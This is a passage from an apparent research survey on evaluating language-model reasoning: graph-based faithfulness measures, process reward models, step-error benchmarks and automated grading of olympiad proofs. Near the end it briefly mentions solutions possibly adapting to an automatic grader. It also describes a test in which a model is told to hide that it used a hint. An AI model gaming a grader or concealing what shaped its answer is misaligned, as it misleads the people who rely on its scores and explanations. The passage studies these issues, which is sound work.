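Banfi and colleagues measured waste differently, by merging repeated steps, removing those that GPT-5 Mini considered redundant and calculating how many remained. By this measure, 60% of the 7B model's steps and 41% of the 14B model's were waste. CoTJudger gave the same two models higher ratios, 0.710 and 0.754, on a broader set of questions. For the longest third of the 7B model's chains, however, Banfi and colleagues' figures imply that only about 1% of the steps remained, or one step in a chain of 100. One step is unlikely to be enough to solve a graduate-level science question, so their method probably removes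 too much from long chains.

### Graphs and faithfulness

A graph drawn from the text shows which steps appear to support each other. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare this with what the model used. For each step, a language model finds a minimal set of premises, much as in PARC. They then measure how much the probabilities of the model's next words change when it can't see certain earlier steps. If *D*₁ is the dependence on earlier steps outside the premises and *D*₂ is the dependence on the premises, then

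unfaithfulness = *D*₁ / (*D*₁ + *D*₂).

In a test of the measure, Qwen3-30B was told that an expert considered its original answer correct, and was instructed not to mention this. Unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a set of harder problems. These changes are in the right direction but small.

Liu and colleagues also measure inefficiency as the share of the model's total dependence that goes to steps with no path to the answer. On MATH, this share fell from 35.6% to 17.7% when they asked Qwen3-30B to avoid unnecessary reasoning.

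Neither measure was consistently related to whether the answer was correct. When the researchers deleted the steps with no path to the answer and had the models answer again, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. This suggests that those steps were unnecessary for the final answer, although some may have helped the model find the remaining steps.

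Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, compare several chains for the same question. Their system, GRAPHEVAL, has a model write 20 short chains and state which earlier steps each step depends on. GPT-4o divides the steps into individual facts, and a program calculates how much it would have to change each graph to match each of the others. Replacing one fact with a similar one costs little, so the comparison uses meaning as well as shape. The coherence score is

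1 / (1 + average distance between the graphs).

An average distance of 0.25 would give a coherence of 0.8.

Early answering is a test of faithfulness in which the model receives the facts in a chain gradually. If it reaches its answer before seeing them all, the chain counts as less faithful. More coherent sets of chains were less faithful on this test in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, though the relationship was weaker for the most capable model.

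Revalor and colleagues attribute this to models repeating the same flawed shortcut. But elsewhere in the paper they argue that such behaviour increases the distance between graphs, which would lower coherence. A simpler explanation is that high coherence could be a sign of an easy question. A model that knows the answer from the start will probably write similar chains each time and answer early.

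They also used the graphs to choose an answer, by selecting the chain most similar to the others instead of taking a majority vote. This lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 7.6 points on GSM8K and 9.0 points on a set of medical exam questions, but made no significant difference for a larger model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When only one method was right, the reasoning behind its answer was sound 79.5% of the time for the graph method and 57.6% for the majority vote, averaged over models and datasets. The graph method seems to avoid some lucky guesses, but the weakest model gets fewer answers right with it.

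### Sequences of arguments and derivations

Kim and Yang's *TRACE* (2026) scores how a chain presents its argument, using Stephen Toulmin's theory of the parts of an argument. This TRACE is unrelated to the scheme of the same name for recording an AI agent's commitments. A small classifier labels each sentence with one or more of eight types. Six come from Toulmin: claim, evidence, warrant (the reason the evidence supports the claim), backing for the warrant, qualifier and rebuttal. The other two, monitoring and evaluation, come from a theory of how people think about their own thinking.

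The score gives a weight of 0.7 to whether each sentence has an acceptable combination of types, and 0.3 to whether neighbouring sentences are in a good order. Evidence followed by a claim is good, while monitoring followed by a qualifier counts as hesitation. Because the score uses only the order of neighbouring sentences, it treats a chain as a sequence and doesn't show which steps depend on each other.

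Across seven models and 39 benchmarks, *TRACE* scores had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy. The correlation is between averages for whole benchmarks, so it doesn't show that the score can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. Part of it probably reflects difficulty, since models tend to be more accurate and less hesitant on easy questions. On the AIME mathematics competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had TRACE scores of 0.582 and 0.581, but Claude solved 32% of the problems and DeepSeek solved 92%.

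The score also cannot directly detect false statements. "Peter buys popcorn twice" could count as evidence and "so he spends 14 dollars on it" as a claim, and the sequence would be rated as good even if the amount were wrong.

In *DAG-Math*, Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues treat a mathematical solution as a route through a graph whose points are intermediate results and whose arrows are applications of rules. Their measure, logical closeness, is how well a model's chain of steps follows such a graph. They found significant differences in logical closeness between families of models that were about equally likely to get at least one answer right in several attempts. The measure therefore provides information that accuracy doesn't, but it requires models to write their solutions in a special format.

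### Graphs of a model's internal computation

All of these methods work from what a model writes. At Meta, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, instead graphed what happens inside Llama 3.1 8B as it writes a step. They replaced parts of the model with components whose activity is easier to interpret, traced which internal features influenced the output, and trained a classifier to predict from this graph whether the step was correct. The classifier's AUROC was 0.92 on arithmetic, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative, but only 0.70 on GSM8K, compared with 0.63. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on GSM8K, so the signs of an error seem to differ between tasks. Shape wasn't the main source of information here either, because removing measures of shape from the classifier's inputs reduced the arithmetic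 score less than removing either of the other two groups of inputs. The method can still help explain an error. When the model evaluated 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), it multiplied 7 by 14 too early. Zhao and colleagues switched off a highly active feature associated with multiplication, and the model then added first and reached the correct answer, 147. They consider that the method takes too much computation for routine grading.

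### What people judged

Human judgement played a limited part in these studies:

| Method | What it predicts or measures | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| CoT2Graph | correct answers, redundant steps, hallucinated steps | the types of 95 links |
| LCoT-GV | correct answers | nothing reported |
| CoTJudger | redundancy | nothing reported |
| GRAPHEVAL | faithfulness | whether sampled chains were sound |
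| TRACE | quality of argument, compared with benchmark accuracy | the types of 400 sentences |
| Meta's internal graphs | correct steps | whether about 700 steps were correct |

None of the results above comes from directly comparing a graph score with human ratings of reasoning quality, which is how He and colleagues tested SocREval. DAG-Math's abstract mentions no human ratings, and the main tests by Liu and colleagues use altered prompts.

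For CoT2Graph, Llama's link labels agreed with the majority vote of three annotators, with a kappa of 0.82, but one annotator was another language model. Only one of the 95 links had the label "repetition", which the program uses to decide which steps to merge. People didn't check the labels for redundant and hallucinated steps.

The three researchers who labelled sentences for TRACE agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.67. They identified the role of each sentence but did not judge whether it was true or well supported.

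GRAPHEVAL comes closest to a test against human judgement. One person and Gemini 3 Pro judged the reasoning in a sample of cases where the graph method and the majority vote disagreed, and their judgements agreed with a kappa of 0.91. Because only one person reviewed the cases, the result cannot show how closely two people would have agreed.

In Meta's study, four authors checked steps from arithmetic and logic problems. They agreed with each other 87.3% of the time (kappa 0.42), and their consensus matched a model judge 84.1% of the time (kappa 0.26). Most disagreements, both among the authors and with the model, were about steps that came after an earlier mistake. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept each chain only up to its first wrong step.

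## Finding the step where an error occurs

Disagreement about the steps that follow a mistake also complicates tests of whether a grader can locate an error. There are three versions of the task:

- name the first wrong step, or report that there is none
- label every step as right or wrong
- say what kind of error a wrong step contains.

In the faulty cinema chain, the first wrong step is clearly step 1. Labelling every step is harder, because judges could disagree on whether to pass an accumulation error like step 2. Zheng and colleagues give this as their reason for limiting ProcessBench to finding the first error.

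Labeling only the first error is simple, but it loses information when a chain contains several unrelated mistakes, as the one about the runner Finley does. A grader that misses the first mistake but finds the second gets no credit.

Experts don't always agree even on where the first error is. For the grade-school problems in ProcessBench, the first three experts agreed on 95.9% of the error-free solutions but only 66.7% of the faulty ones. For the olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, the figures were 80.1% and 47.8%. Agreement across all solutions was lower, because these percentages exclude the ones that Zheng and colleagues discarded for lack of agreement.

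Naming the type of error adds another source of disagreement. Zheng and colleagues asked their experts to look for mathematical, logical and conceptual errors and for missing justifications, but not to say which type they had found. Error types can still be useful inside a grader. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) describes a grader called PathFinder-PRM, which first estimates whether a step contains a mathematical error or an inconsistency, then uses both estimates to score the step.

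### When a chain corrects itself

Reasoning models often make a mistake, notice it and recover. Suppose a model solves the cinema problem like this:

1. He spends 7 × 2 = 14 dollars on popcorn.
2. That leaves 42 − 14 = 28 dollars for films.
3. Wait, 14 dollars is the price of one ticket and one popcorn.
4. He can go 42 / 14 = 3 times.

The first error is still in step 1, but marking every later step wrong would reject the two steps that solve the problem. Yang, He and colleagues (2025) propose two rules for such chains in *Beyond the First Error*. Under error propagation, a step that builds on a mistake is also wrong. Under error cessation, a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach is right. Steps 1 and 2 would then be wrong, and steps 3 and 4 right.

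Yang and colleagues then tested three trained graders on solutions that all reached the correct answer. Some were sound throughout, and others contained a mistake that the model later corrected. The table shows how often each grader accepted the solutions.

| Grader | Sound throughout | Mistake, then correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

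Whether the second column shows a weakness depends on the purpose. Someone choosing between finished solutions would want to keep a chain that recovered from an error, while someone looking for the first error would want a warning about it. Chains are commonly given the score of their weakest step, which would mean rejecting the corrected cinema chain even though its final solution is sound.

### Five test sets

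ProcessBench and *Hard2Verify* contain mistakes that models made on their own. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, and Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic-PRMBench*, instead had GPT-4o plant mistakes in correct chains. The fifth set, DeltaBench, covers the long chains of reasoning models and comes from He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*

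| Test set | Chains | Errors | Labels | What the grader must find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 3,400 | natural | experts with doctoral-level mathematics | first wrong step |
| PRMBench | 6,216 | planted | GPT-4o, with volunteers checking a tenth | every wrong step |
| Socratic-PRMBench | 2,995 | planted | GPT-4o, filtered by Gemini 2.5 Pro | every wrong step |
| DeltaBench | 1,236 | natural | people with master's degrees or doctorates | every wrong section |
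| Hard2Verify | 200 | natural | mathematicians, most with advanced degrees | every wrong step, or the first |

**ProcessBench** contains solutions written by twelve open models, with 400 to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each to problems from MATH and two olympiad-level collections. The models broke up their work so differently that Zheng and colleagues removed all the line breaks and had another model add new ones. The experts also received reference solutions because they hesitated over problems they couldn't solve themselves. Among solutions with correct answers, those to harder problems were much more likely to contain a wrong step. The share was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH and about half for Omni-MATH.

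**PRMBench** starts from correct solutions in the human-labelled PRM800K dataset. GPT-4o rewrote them to contain one of eight kinds of flaw, including circular reasoning, a missing condition and a rule applied where it doesn't hold. A ninth category has only correct solutions, to check that graders accept different routes to the same answer. Volunteers who reviewed a sample of the changes judged just over 92% of them to be correct and reasonable, so even a perfect grader would disagree with some of the labels.

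PRMBench also counts an unnecessary step as a flaw. These steps are hard for graders to detect, probably because a redundant step can be true. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 50.4 on redundancy, about the level of guessing, and 73.7 on false statements.

**Socratic-PRMBench** sorts its flaws by what a step is trying to do:

| Pattern | Purpose of the step | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation | restate the problem | 313 |
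| Decomposition | divide it into smaller problems | 463 |
| Regather | collect the relevant facts and principles | 463 |
| Deduction | draw a conclusion from premises | 926 |
| Verification | check earlier work and correct it | 215 |
| Integration | combine conclusions | 615 |

These divide further into 20 error types. In one example, a plan for solving a differential equation left out the substitution needed to determine the constant *C*. A grader flagged the faulty deduction in step 5 but missed the earlier error in the plan at step 2.

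Only the classification into six patterns is Socratic. Li and colleagues say that Socrates's logic inspired the patterns, and they cite a 2023 paper on having language models question themselves. But the grader neither answers a series of questions nor generates its own about the chain. It labels steps just as it would for PRMBench, so a high score is not evidence that Socratic prompting works.

**DeltaBench** contains reasoning chains from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The chains average 4,418 tokens. Labelling each line would have been slow, so GPT-4 grouped the lines into about 16 sections per chain, each covering one subtask. Annotators marked whether each section contained an error, whether it was useful, and whether any reflection in it helped. About 68% of the reflections did not help, which suggests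 that corrections as successful as the one in the cinema example were fairly unusual in these models. However, the researchers selected chains that were likely to contain errors, so they are not a random sample.

***Hard2Verify*** is the smallest set but has the hardest problems, 80 of them from recent olympiads and similar competitions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and labelling their 1,860 steps took over 500 hours. More than three quarters of the solutions are to open-ended problems, so a grader can't rely on remembering an answer. *Hard2Verify* also labels strictly, counting a step as wrong if it derives from a mistake or uses a result without justifying it. By this standard, only 4 of Claude's 72 solutions were correct throughout.

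### How process reward models learn

A process reward model usually scores each step between 0 and 1. If *y* is the label for a step and *p* is the model's score, training typically reduces

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

The most direct way to get the label *y* is to have a person mark the step right or wrong, as in PRM800K. A cheaper way, which Math-Shepherd made popular, is to estimate *y* from repeated continuations of the solution after that step.

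Suppose a model continues the faulty cinema chain eight times from step 1. Three continuations notice the problem and reach the right answer of 3 visits, and five don't. There are several ways to turn this into a label:

- The success rate itself gives *y* = 3/8 = 0.375. Training then pushes the model's score towards 0.375.
- A rule that accepts a step if any continuation succeeds gives *y* = 1.
- A rule that requires at least half to succeed gives *y* = 0.

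The second rule is common, but here it labels a wrong step as right. This will happen more often with models that are better at correcting themselves.

Eight attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. With 3 successes, the standard error is about 0.17. If a model could recover from a bad step only 10% of the time, it would still have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, and the step would be labelled correct. On hard problems, a model might succeed only 5% of the time from a sound step. All eight attempts would then fail about two times in three, and the step would be labelled wrong.

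The labels depend on which model writes the continuations. Yang and colleagues labelled the same 1,000 solutions with two models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, and the labels matched on only 79% of steps. Agreement was lower for longer solutions. The method also requires a lot of computation. Generating eight continuations for each of about a million steps took 23,040 hours on A100 processors.

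Yang and colleagues preferred to have a reasoning model label the steps directly, using their rules about error propagation and cessation. They trained one grader on these labels and another on labels from continuations, using the same solutions. Each grader then chose from 64 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems. The first picked a correct answer 78.6% of the time and the second 76.0%, a difference of 13 problems. The gain is modest, but the reasoning model's labels were also cheaper.

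A judge can use the later steps as evidence without being misled by the final answer. The labelling prompt in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) includes everything that follows the step. The judge must mark the step wrong if later reasoning had to repair a flaw in it, even if the final answer is right. A judge following this rule would correctly mark step 1 of the corrected cinema chain as wrong.

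### Generative verifiers

A generative verifier usually writes a critique before giving its verdict, which lets it follow detailed criteria and use more computation on a difficult step. An ordinary process reward model produces a score almost immediately. Two graders in these tests do no reasoning before scoring, but they are still called generative because they take their score from the probability of the word "yes" or "no".

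ProcessBench has a good example of a critique. The problem is to find *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, tested the identity with θ = 30° and found that it fails, because cos 150° is negative and cos 30° is positive. The model then identified the right step as the error. Its counterexample lets a person check the verdict in seconds, which a score of 0.2 alone would not.

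Longer reasoning usually helps models find errors. On the task of labelling every step in *Hard2Verify*, raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B from low to high raised its F1 from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over several low-effort attempts barely helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B, probably because each attempt missed the same subtle gaps.

Having a model label every step, then taking the first one labelled wrong, can also work better than asking it directly for the first wrong step. In *Hard2Verify*, this raised GPT-5's F1 from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8. But it helped only 12 of 23 models, mostly the stronger graders, and lowered one model's score by almost 12 points.

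### Trained graders and prompted models

The next table compares some process reward models with general-purpose models that received only a prompt. The first three graders are process reward models.

| Grader | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Socratic-PRMBench | DeltaBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 65.1 | 43.6 | 2.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | – | 65.5 | 68.0 | 29.2 | 32.5 |
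| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 68.2 | – | 26.4 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 66.8 | 70.8 | 30.9 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 67.8 | 73.0 | 28.4 | 45.4 |
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 68.8 | – | 19.9 | – |
| GPT-5 | – | – | – | – | 69.7 |

Scores can be compared only within a column because the benchmarks use different metrics. The ProcessBench and Hard2Verify columns show F1 for finding the first error, calculated from accuracy on chains with and without errors. The PRMBench and Socratic-PRMBench scores combine results on right and wrong steps, and guessing would score about 50. The DeltaBench score combines precision and recall for identifying wrong sections. On PRMBench, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini graded only 394 of the chains.

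None of the prompted models in the table was trained specifically to write critiques. A verifier trained to do so might do better, so the table compares process reward models with capable general models rather than with the best possible generative verifier.

Prompted reasoning models lead on four of the five tests, but training greatly improves a small model. With only a prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9 on ProcessBench. After Zheng and colleagues trained the same model on PRM800K, it scored 56.5, close to Llama 3.3 70B's 58.0. Math-Shepherd, which learned from continuations, scored 31.5.

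Removing doubtful training labels may matter as much as having people write them. Li and colleagues attribute the success of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the strongest process reward model, to the human labels in PRM800K. But *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's developers filtered their data by requiring continuations and a model judge to agree. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was still the strongest overall in a September 2026 comparison of process reward models on ProcessBench, in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). A model trained on automatically produced pseudo-labels did very badly in the same comparison.

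Process reward models' scores drop more as problems get harder. Skywork-PRM-7B fell from 70.8 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench to 21.0 on Omni-MATH, while o1-mini fell only from 93.2 to 82.4. On Hard2Verify, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3. The chains there average 9.3 steps, so a grader that picked at random from the steps and "no error" would score only about 10. The model can therefore locate some errors in olympiad proofs, though not reliably. *Hard2Verify* describes its score as well below random guessing because the paper uses 50 as the score for a guess.

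Surprisingly, GPT-4 Turbo, an older model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, scored highest on DeltaBench, with 40.8. The reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini scored 27.0 and 19.9, although o1-mini was far ahead on ProcessBench. This may be partly because some models report more errors than others. GPT-4 Turbo found 57% of the wrong sections and o1-mini found 23%. A model that is good at finding one decisive mistake may stop there, but DeltaBench requires models to find every mistake. The prompted models also did worse on longer chains, while the scores of process reward models, which grade one section at a time, varied less with length but were lower overall.

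On Socratic-PRMBench, both Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and o3-mini tended to report errors later than they occurred. Math-Shepherd tended to report them too early, often rejecting correct steps near the start. When a grader guides an unfinished solution, a late warning wastes work, and a false one can end a good attempt.

A grader that locates errors well is not necessarily better at choosing answers. Song and colleagues had seven process reward models choose from eight solutions to each problem, and found almost no relationship between how often a model chose a correct answer and its PRMBench score (Somers' D of −0.05). Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMBench score but was second best at choosing. However, the seven models differed by only 2.4 points at choosing, so their order on that task may be mostly noise.

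### Which tests are nearly solved

ProcessBench is the closest to saturation. In December 2024, o1-mini already scored 93.2 on its grade-school problems and 87.9 overall. Zheng and colleagues warn that some labels may be wrong, particularly for the olympiad problems, so labeling errors may account for part of the remaining gap. The set is still useful for comparing small trained graders, which score much lower.

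The other sets had more room when their developers tested them in 2025:

| Test set | Best score | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 68.8 | o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
| Socratic-PRMBench | 75.7 | o3-mini |
| DeltaBench | 40.8 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Hard2Verify, first error | 75.7 | GPT-5, labelling every step |

People scored 83.8 on PRMBench, 15 points above the best model. These figures are out of date, because the models of late 2026 are far better at mathematics. They probably score higher now, especially on *Hard2Verify*, where models that were better at solving hard problems were generally better graders. GPT-5 already had an F1 of 89.5 on an easier version of that test, in which it only had to decide whether a whole solution was free of errors.

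### Planted errors are easier to find

Planting errors makes it easy to build a large test, because the location of each error is already known. But planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones. Mukherjee and colleagues could check this with PERL, which contains both kinds. To plant the errors, GPT-4o changed a step in a correct chain and adjusted the later steps to match. The table shows the percentage of steps that GPT-4o classified correctly when given all the earlier text.

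| Problems | Natural errors | Planted errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.8 | 75.3 | 21.5 |
| MATH | 50.9 | 68.4 | 17.5 |
| Orca-Math | 59.6 | 65.8 | 6.2 |
| MetaMathQA | 56.3 | 71.7 | 15.5 |

All seven models tested did better on planted errors in all four sets of problems, by 5 to 23 points, so the gap can't be mainly due to any advantage GPT-4o might have in recognising its own alterations. Checking steps against their premises raised most scores but didn't remove the gap.

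The gap probably overstates how much easier the planted errors are to find. They were planted in solutions to problems that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, while the natural errors come from problems it got wrong, which are likely to be harder. The scores also include the sound steps in each chain, nearly all of which GPT-4o marks as correct, so a chain whose error comes late will get a higher score even if GPT-4o misses the error. A fairer test would match natural and planted errors by problem and by position in the chain.

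Planted errors may still work fairly well for ranking graders. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked first, second and third on both real and planted errors, though Llama 3.1 8B fell from fourth on real errors to sixth on planted ones. PRMBench and Socratic-PRMBench are therefore more useful for comparing graders, or for finding which flaws they overlook, than for estimating how many real errors a grader would catch.

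### Checking labels made by models

Most large sets of step labels now come from models, so the accuracy of these labels affects both training and testing. Ni and colleagues labeled steps with DeepSeek-R1 and compared its labels with human ones. They matched on 95% of steps in a sample from PRM800K, and on about 90% of 1,000 steps from planning tasks, proofs and general-knowledge questions. DeepSeek-R1 was given the correct answer and any supporting evidence, which a grader in practice would often lack.

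The significance of these figures depends on how many steps were wrong. In Ni and colleagues' main tests with Qwen3-8B, about 12% of the steps on general-knowledge questions were wrong, so a judge that marked every step correct would have been right about 88% of the time. Around half the steps in the planning tasks were wrong, so 90% agreement there would be much more impressive. A kappa for each task would show how far agreement exceeded chance.

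The same caution applies to Socratic-PRMBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which planted errors were good enough to keep. Three volunteers checked a tenth of the data and agreed with Gemini 93.3% of the time. But Gemini accepted 92.7% of the chains, so a volunteer who approved every chain would have agreed with it about as often. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that Gemini can recognise a bad example, although Li and colleagues call it strong evidence that Gemini can replace human annotators for this filtering.

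Imperfect labels can be good enough for training. Ni and colleagues trained small probes, with fewer than 10 million parameters, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its latest step was correct. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a grader finds most wrong steps with few false alarms. For Qwen3-8B, the best probe trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels averaged 0.58, and one trained on Qwen3-8B's labels of its own steps averaged 0.60. The best process reward model averaged 0.57, and random scores averaged 0.28. The process reward model did slightly better on mathematics, and the probes did better on the other subjects.

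Labels used for testing need to be more accurate than labels used for training. DeepSeek-R1 supplied both for the probes, so any mistake it makes consistently would be treated as correct in the scoring.

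## Grading proofs and professional arguments

When a proof has no final answer to check, usually only an expert can say whether a grader has judged it correctly. Requiring a proof is a stricter test even when a problem has a final answer. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), when Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues required a valid proof as well as a correct final answer on competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

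The expert has to decide how much a proof may leave out, how much an unfinished one is worth and whether an unfamiliar approach works. Competitions handle much of this with a marking scheme, which divides the points for a problem (usually seven) among the stages of the expected solution. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, give the scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The solver learns something about the coefficients of a polynomial with distinct, non-zero roots, and must prove that at least one root is not a real number. The points are:

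- 1 for reducing the problem to its simplest case
- 2 for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position
- 2 for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row
- 2 for proving that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots.

A proof that stops after the second stage gets at most 3 points, and one with a flawed last stage gets at most 5. Graders deduct 1 point for a small gap. The two standard proofs of the last stage, by Rolle's theorem and by Descartes' rule of signs, both earn full marks. Because no scheme can list every route, Ma and colleagues told their experts to use the scheme as a guide and to credit valid alternatives.

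### Proofs that experts have graded

Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or nearly qualified for it. After a pilot with about 300 proofs, they wrote down what a correct proof could leave out. Most remaining disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so better instructions couldn't have resolved them.

Ma and colleagues used five experts to build ProofBench. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) released IMO-Bench, which includes a problem set, IMO-ProofBench, and a set of graded proofs, IMO-GradingBench. For the newest collection, presented in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions.

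| Collection | Proofs | Problems | Scale | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Proof Corpus | 5,062 | 1,010 | correct or incorrect | 90.4% |
| ProofBench | 435 | 145 | 0 to 7 | 87.5% within one point |
| IMO-GradingBench | 1,000 | 30 | 0 to 7 | – |
| Ospanov and colleagues | 48 | 6 | 0 to 7 | 85% within one point |

### Deciding whether a proof is correct

Dekoninck and colleagues tested model graders on 292 proofs. Only 36% of the proofs were correct, so a grader that rejected every proof would be right 64% of the time. The table shows the percentage of proofs on which each grader matched the human verdict.

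| Grader | One attempt | Majority of five | One attempt, with a reference proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3 | 90.8 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4 | 88.1 | 82.7 |
| o3 | 83.1 | 84.3 | 85.9 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 70.7 | 71.3 | 75.4 |
| The same 8B model, trained on the corpus | 83.8 | 88.1 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4 | 60.8 | – |

GPT-5 matched the human verdicts 89.3% of the time, about as often as two experts matched each other (90.4%). Expert errors limit the possible score here too. If two experts err independently with probability *p*, they agree with probability (1 − *p*)² + *p*², so 90.4% agreement implies that *p* is about 5%. A grader that was always right would then match about 95% of the verdicts, and GPT-5's score would mean it was right about 94% of the time. But experts and models may well miss the same subtle gaps, in which case GPT-5's true accuracy is lower.

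For most of the project, the experts also saw summaries by o4-mini that listed possible faults without giving a verdict. The summaries could have biased the experts towards o4-mini's verdicts, but the model's verdicts agreed with theirs no more often after the summaries were introduced.

A reference proof made little difference in this test, but it seems to matter more when the grader is weak. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested newer models on 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, giving them a reference proof and a general rubric. It counted a score of 6 or 7 as a pass.

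| Grader | Agreement with experts | Kappa | Cost for 200 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 0.65 | $28.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | 0 | $0 |

The order of the top four means little, because GPT-OSS-120B's result was the best of four runs that averaged 85.1%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash overtook it on the full set of 1,000 proofs. The test does show that two cheap open models did about as well as models costing far more. Grayzel contrasts this with work by Naik and colleagues, in which cheap graders without a reference trailed the leading ones by about 10% in accuracy. The reference plausibly supplies some of the mathematics that a weak grader couldn't have done.

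Grayzel also combined the three open models on all 1,000 proofs, of which the experts had passed 341. A majority vote passed about 418, including 107 that the experts had failed. Requiring all three models to agree cut the total to about 310 and the wrong passes to 45, about one in seven, but it also rejected 76 proofs that the experts had passed. Some of the wrongly passed proofs were probably close to correct, since the experts could give 4 or 5 points and the models were told to use only 0, 1, 6 or 7.

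### Partial credit

Luong and colleagues built an automatic grader by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines. They tested it on 840 proofs by 14 models. The grader's average grades for each model correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on the easier half of IMO-ProofBench and 0.93 on the harder half. Across 170 internal Google systems, the correlation on the harder half was 0.87.

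The results look much worse on IMO-GradingBench, where graders had to sort each proof into one of four grades, from incorrect to correct. The best grader, o3, was right 54.0% of the time. Guessing would get about 25%, since the grades are roughly balanced. Luong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the graders seeing only the problem and the proof, and to the benchmark scoring each verdict separately instead of averaging over 30 problems.

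Averaging over many problems greatly reduces the effect of errors on single proofs. If a grader's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 points, its average over 30 problems will typically be off by about 2/√30, or 0.37 points. The models' average scores on the harder problems ranged from 0.2 to 4.6 points out of 7, so the ranking could be nearly right even though the grade on any one proof was unreliable. Luong and colleagues recommend using the automatic grader alongside human checking when individual grades matter. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) roughly follows this approach. Most of its results come from the automatic grader, but olympiad medallists and mathematicians also graded one full run for each of two models. The researchers treat any gap between the two sets of grades as a possible sign that the solutions had adapted to the automatic grader.

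#### What the marking scheme adds

Ma and colleagues separated the effect of the marking scheme from that of the reference solution. The table shows the average gap between each grader's score and the experts' score, in points out of 7.

| Grader | Neither | Reference | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
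| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The scheme helped every grader more than the reference did. Adding the reference to the scheme helped only o3. Without either, o3 mainly misjudged how much progress a proof had made. It scored weak proofs 1.7 points higher and strong ones 0.8 points lower than when it had both. This may explain why a reference made so little difference in the Open Proof Corpus, where one fatal error fails a proof and graders don't have to measure progress.

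However, some of the improvement comes from giving the models the same grading schemes as the experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these schemes, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable, but two reasonable schemes could divide the seven points differently. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme instead, its agreement with the experts fell. The gain from writing a scheme for a new problem is therefore likely to be smaller than the table suggests, unless the human graders use the same scheme.

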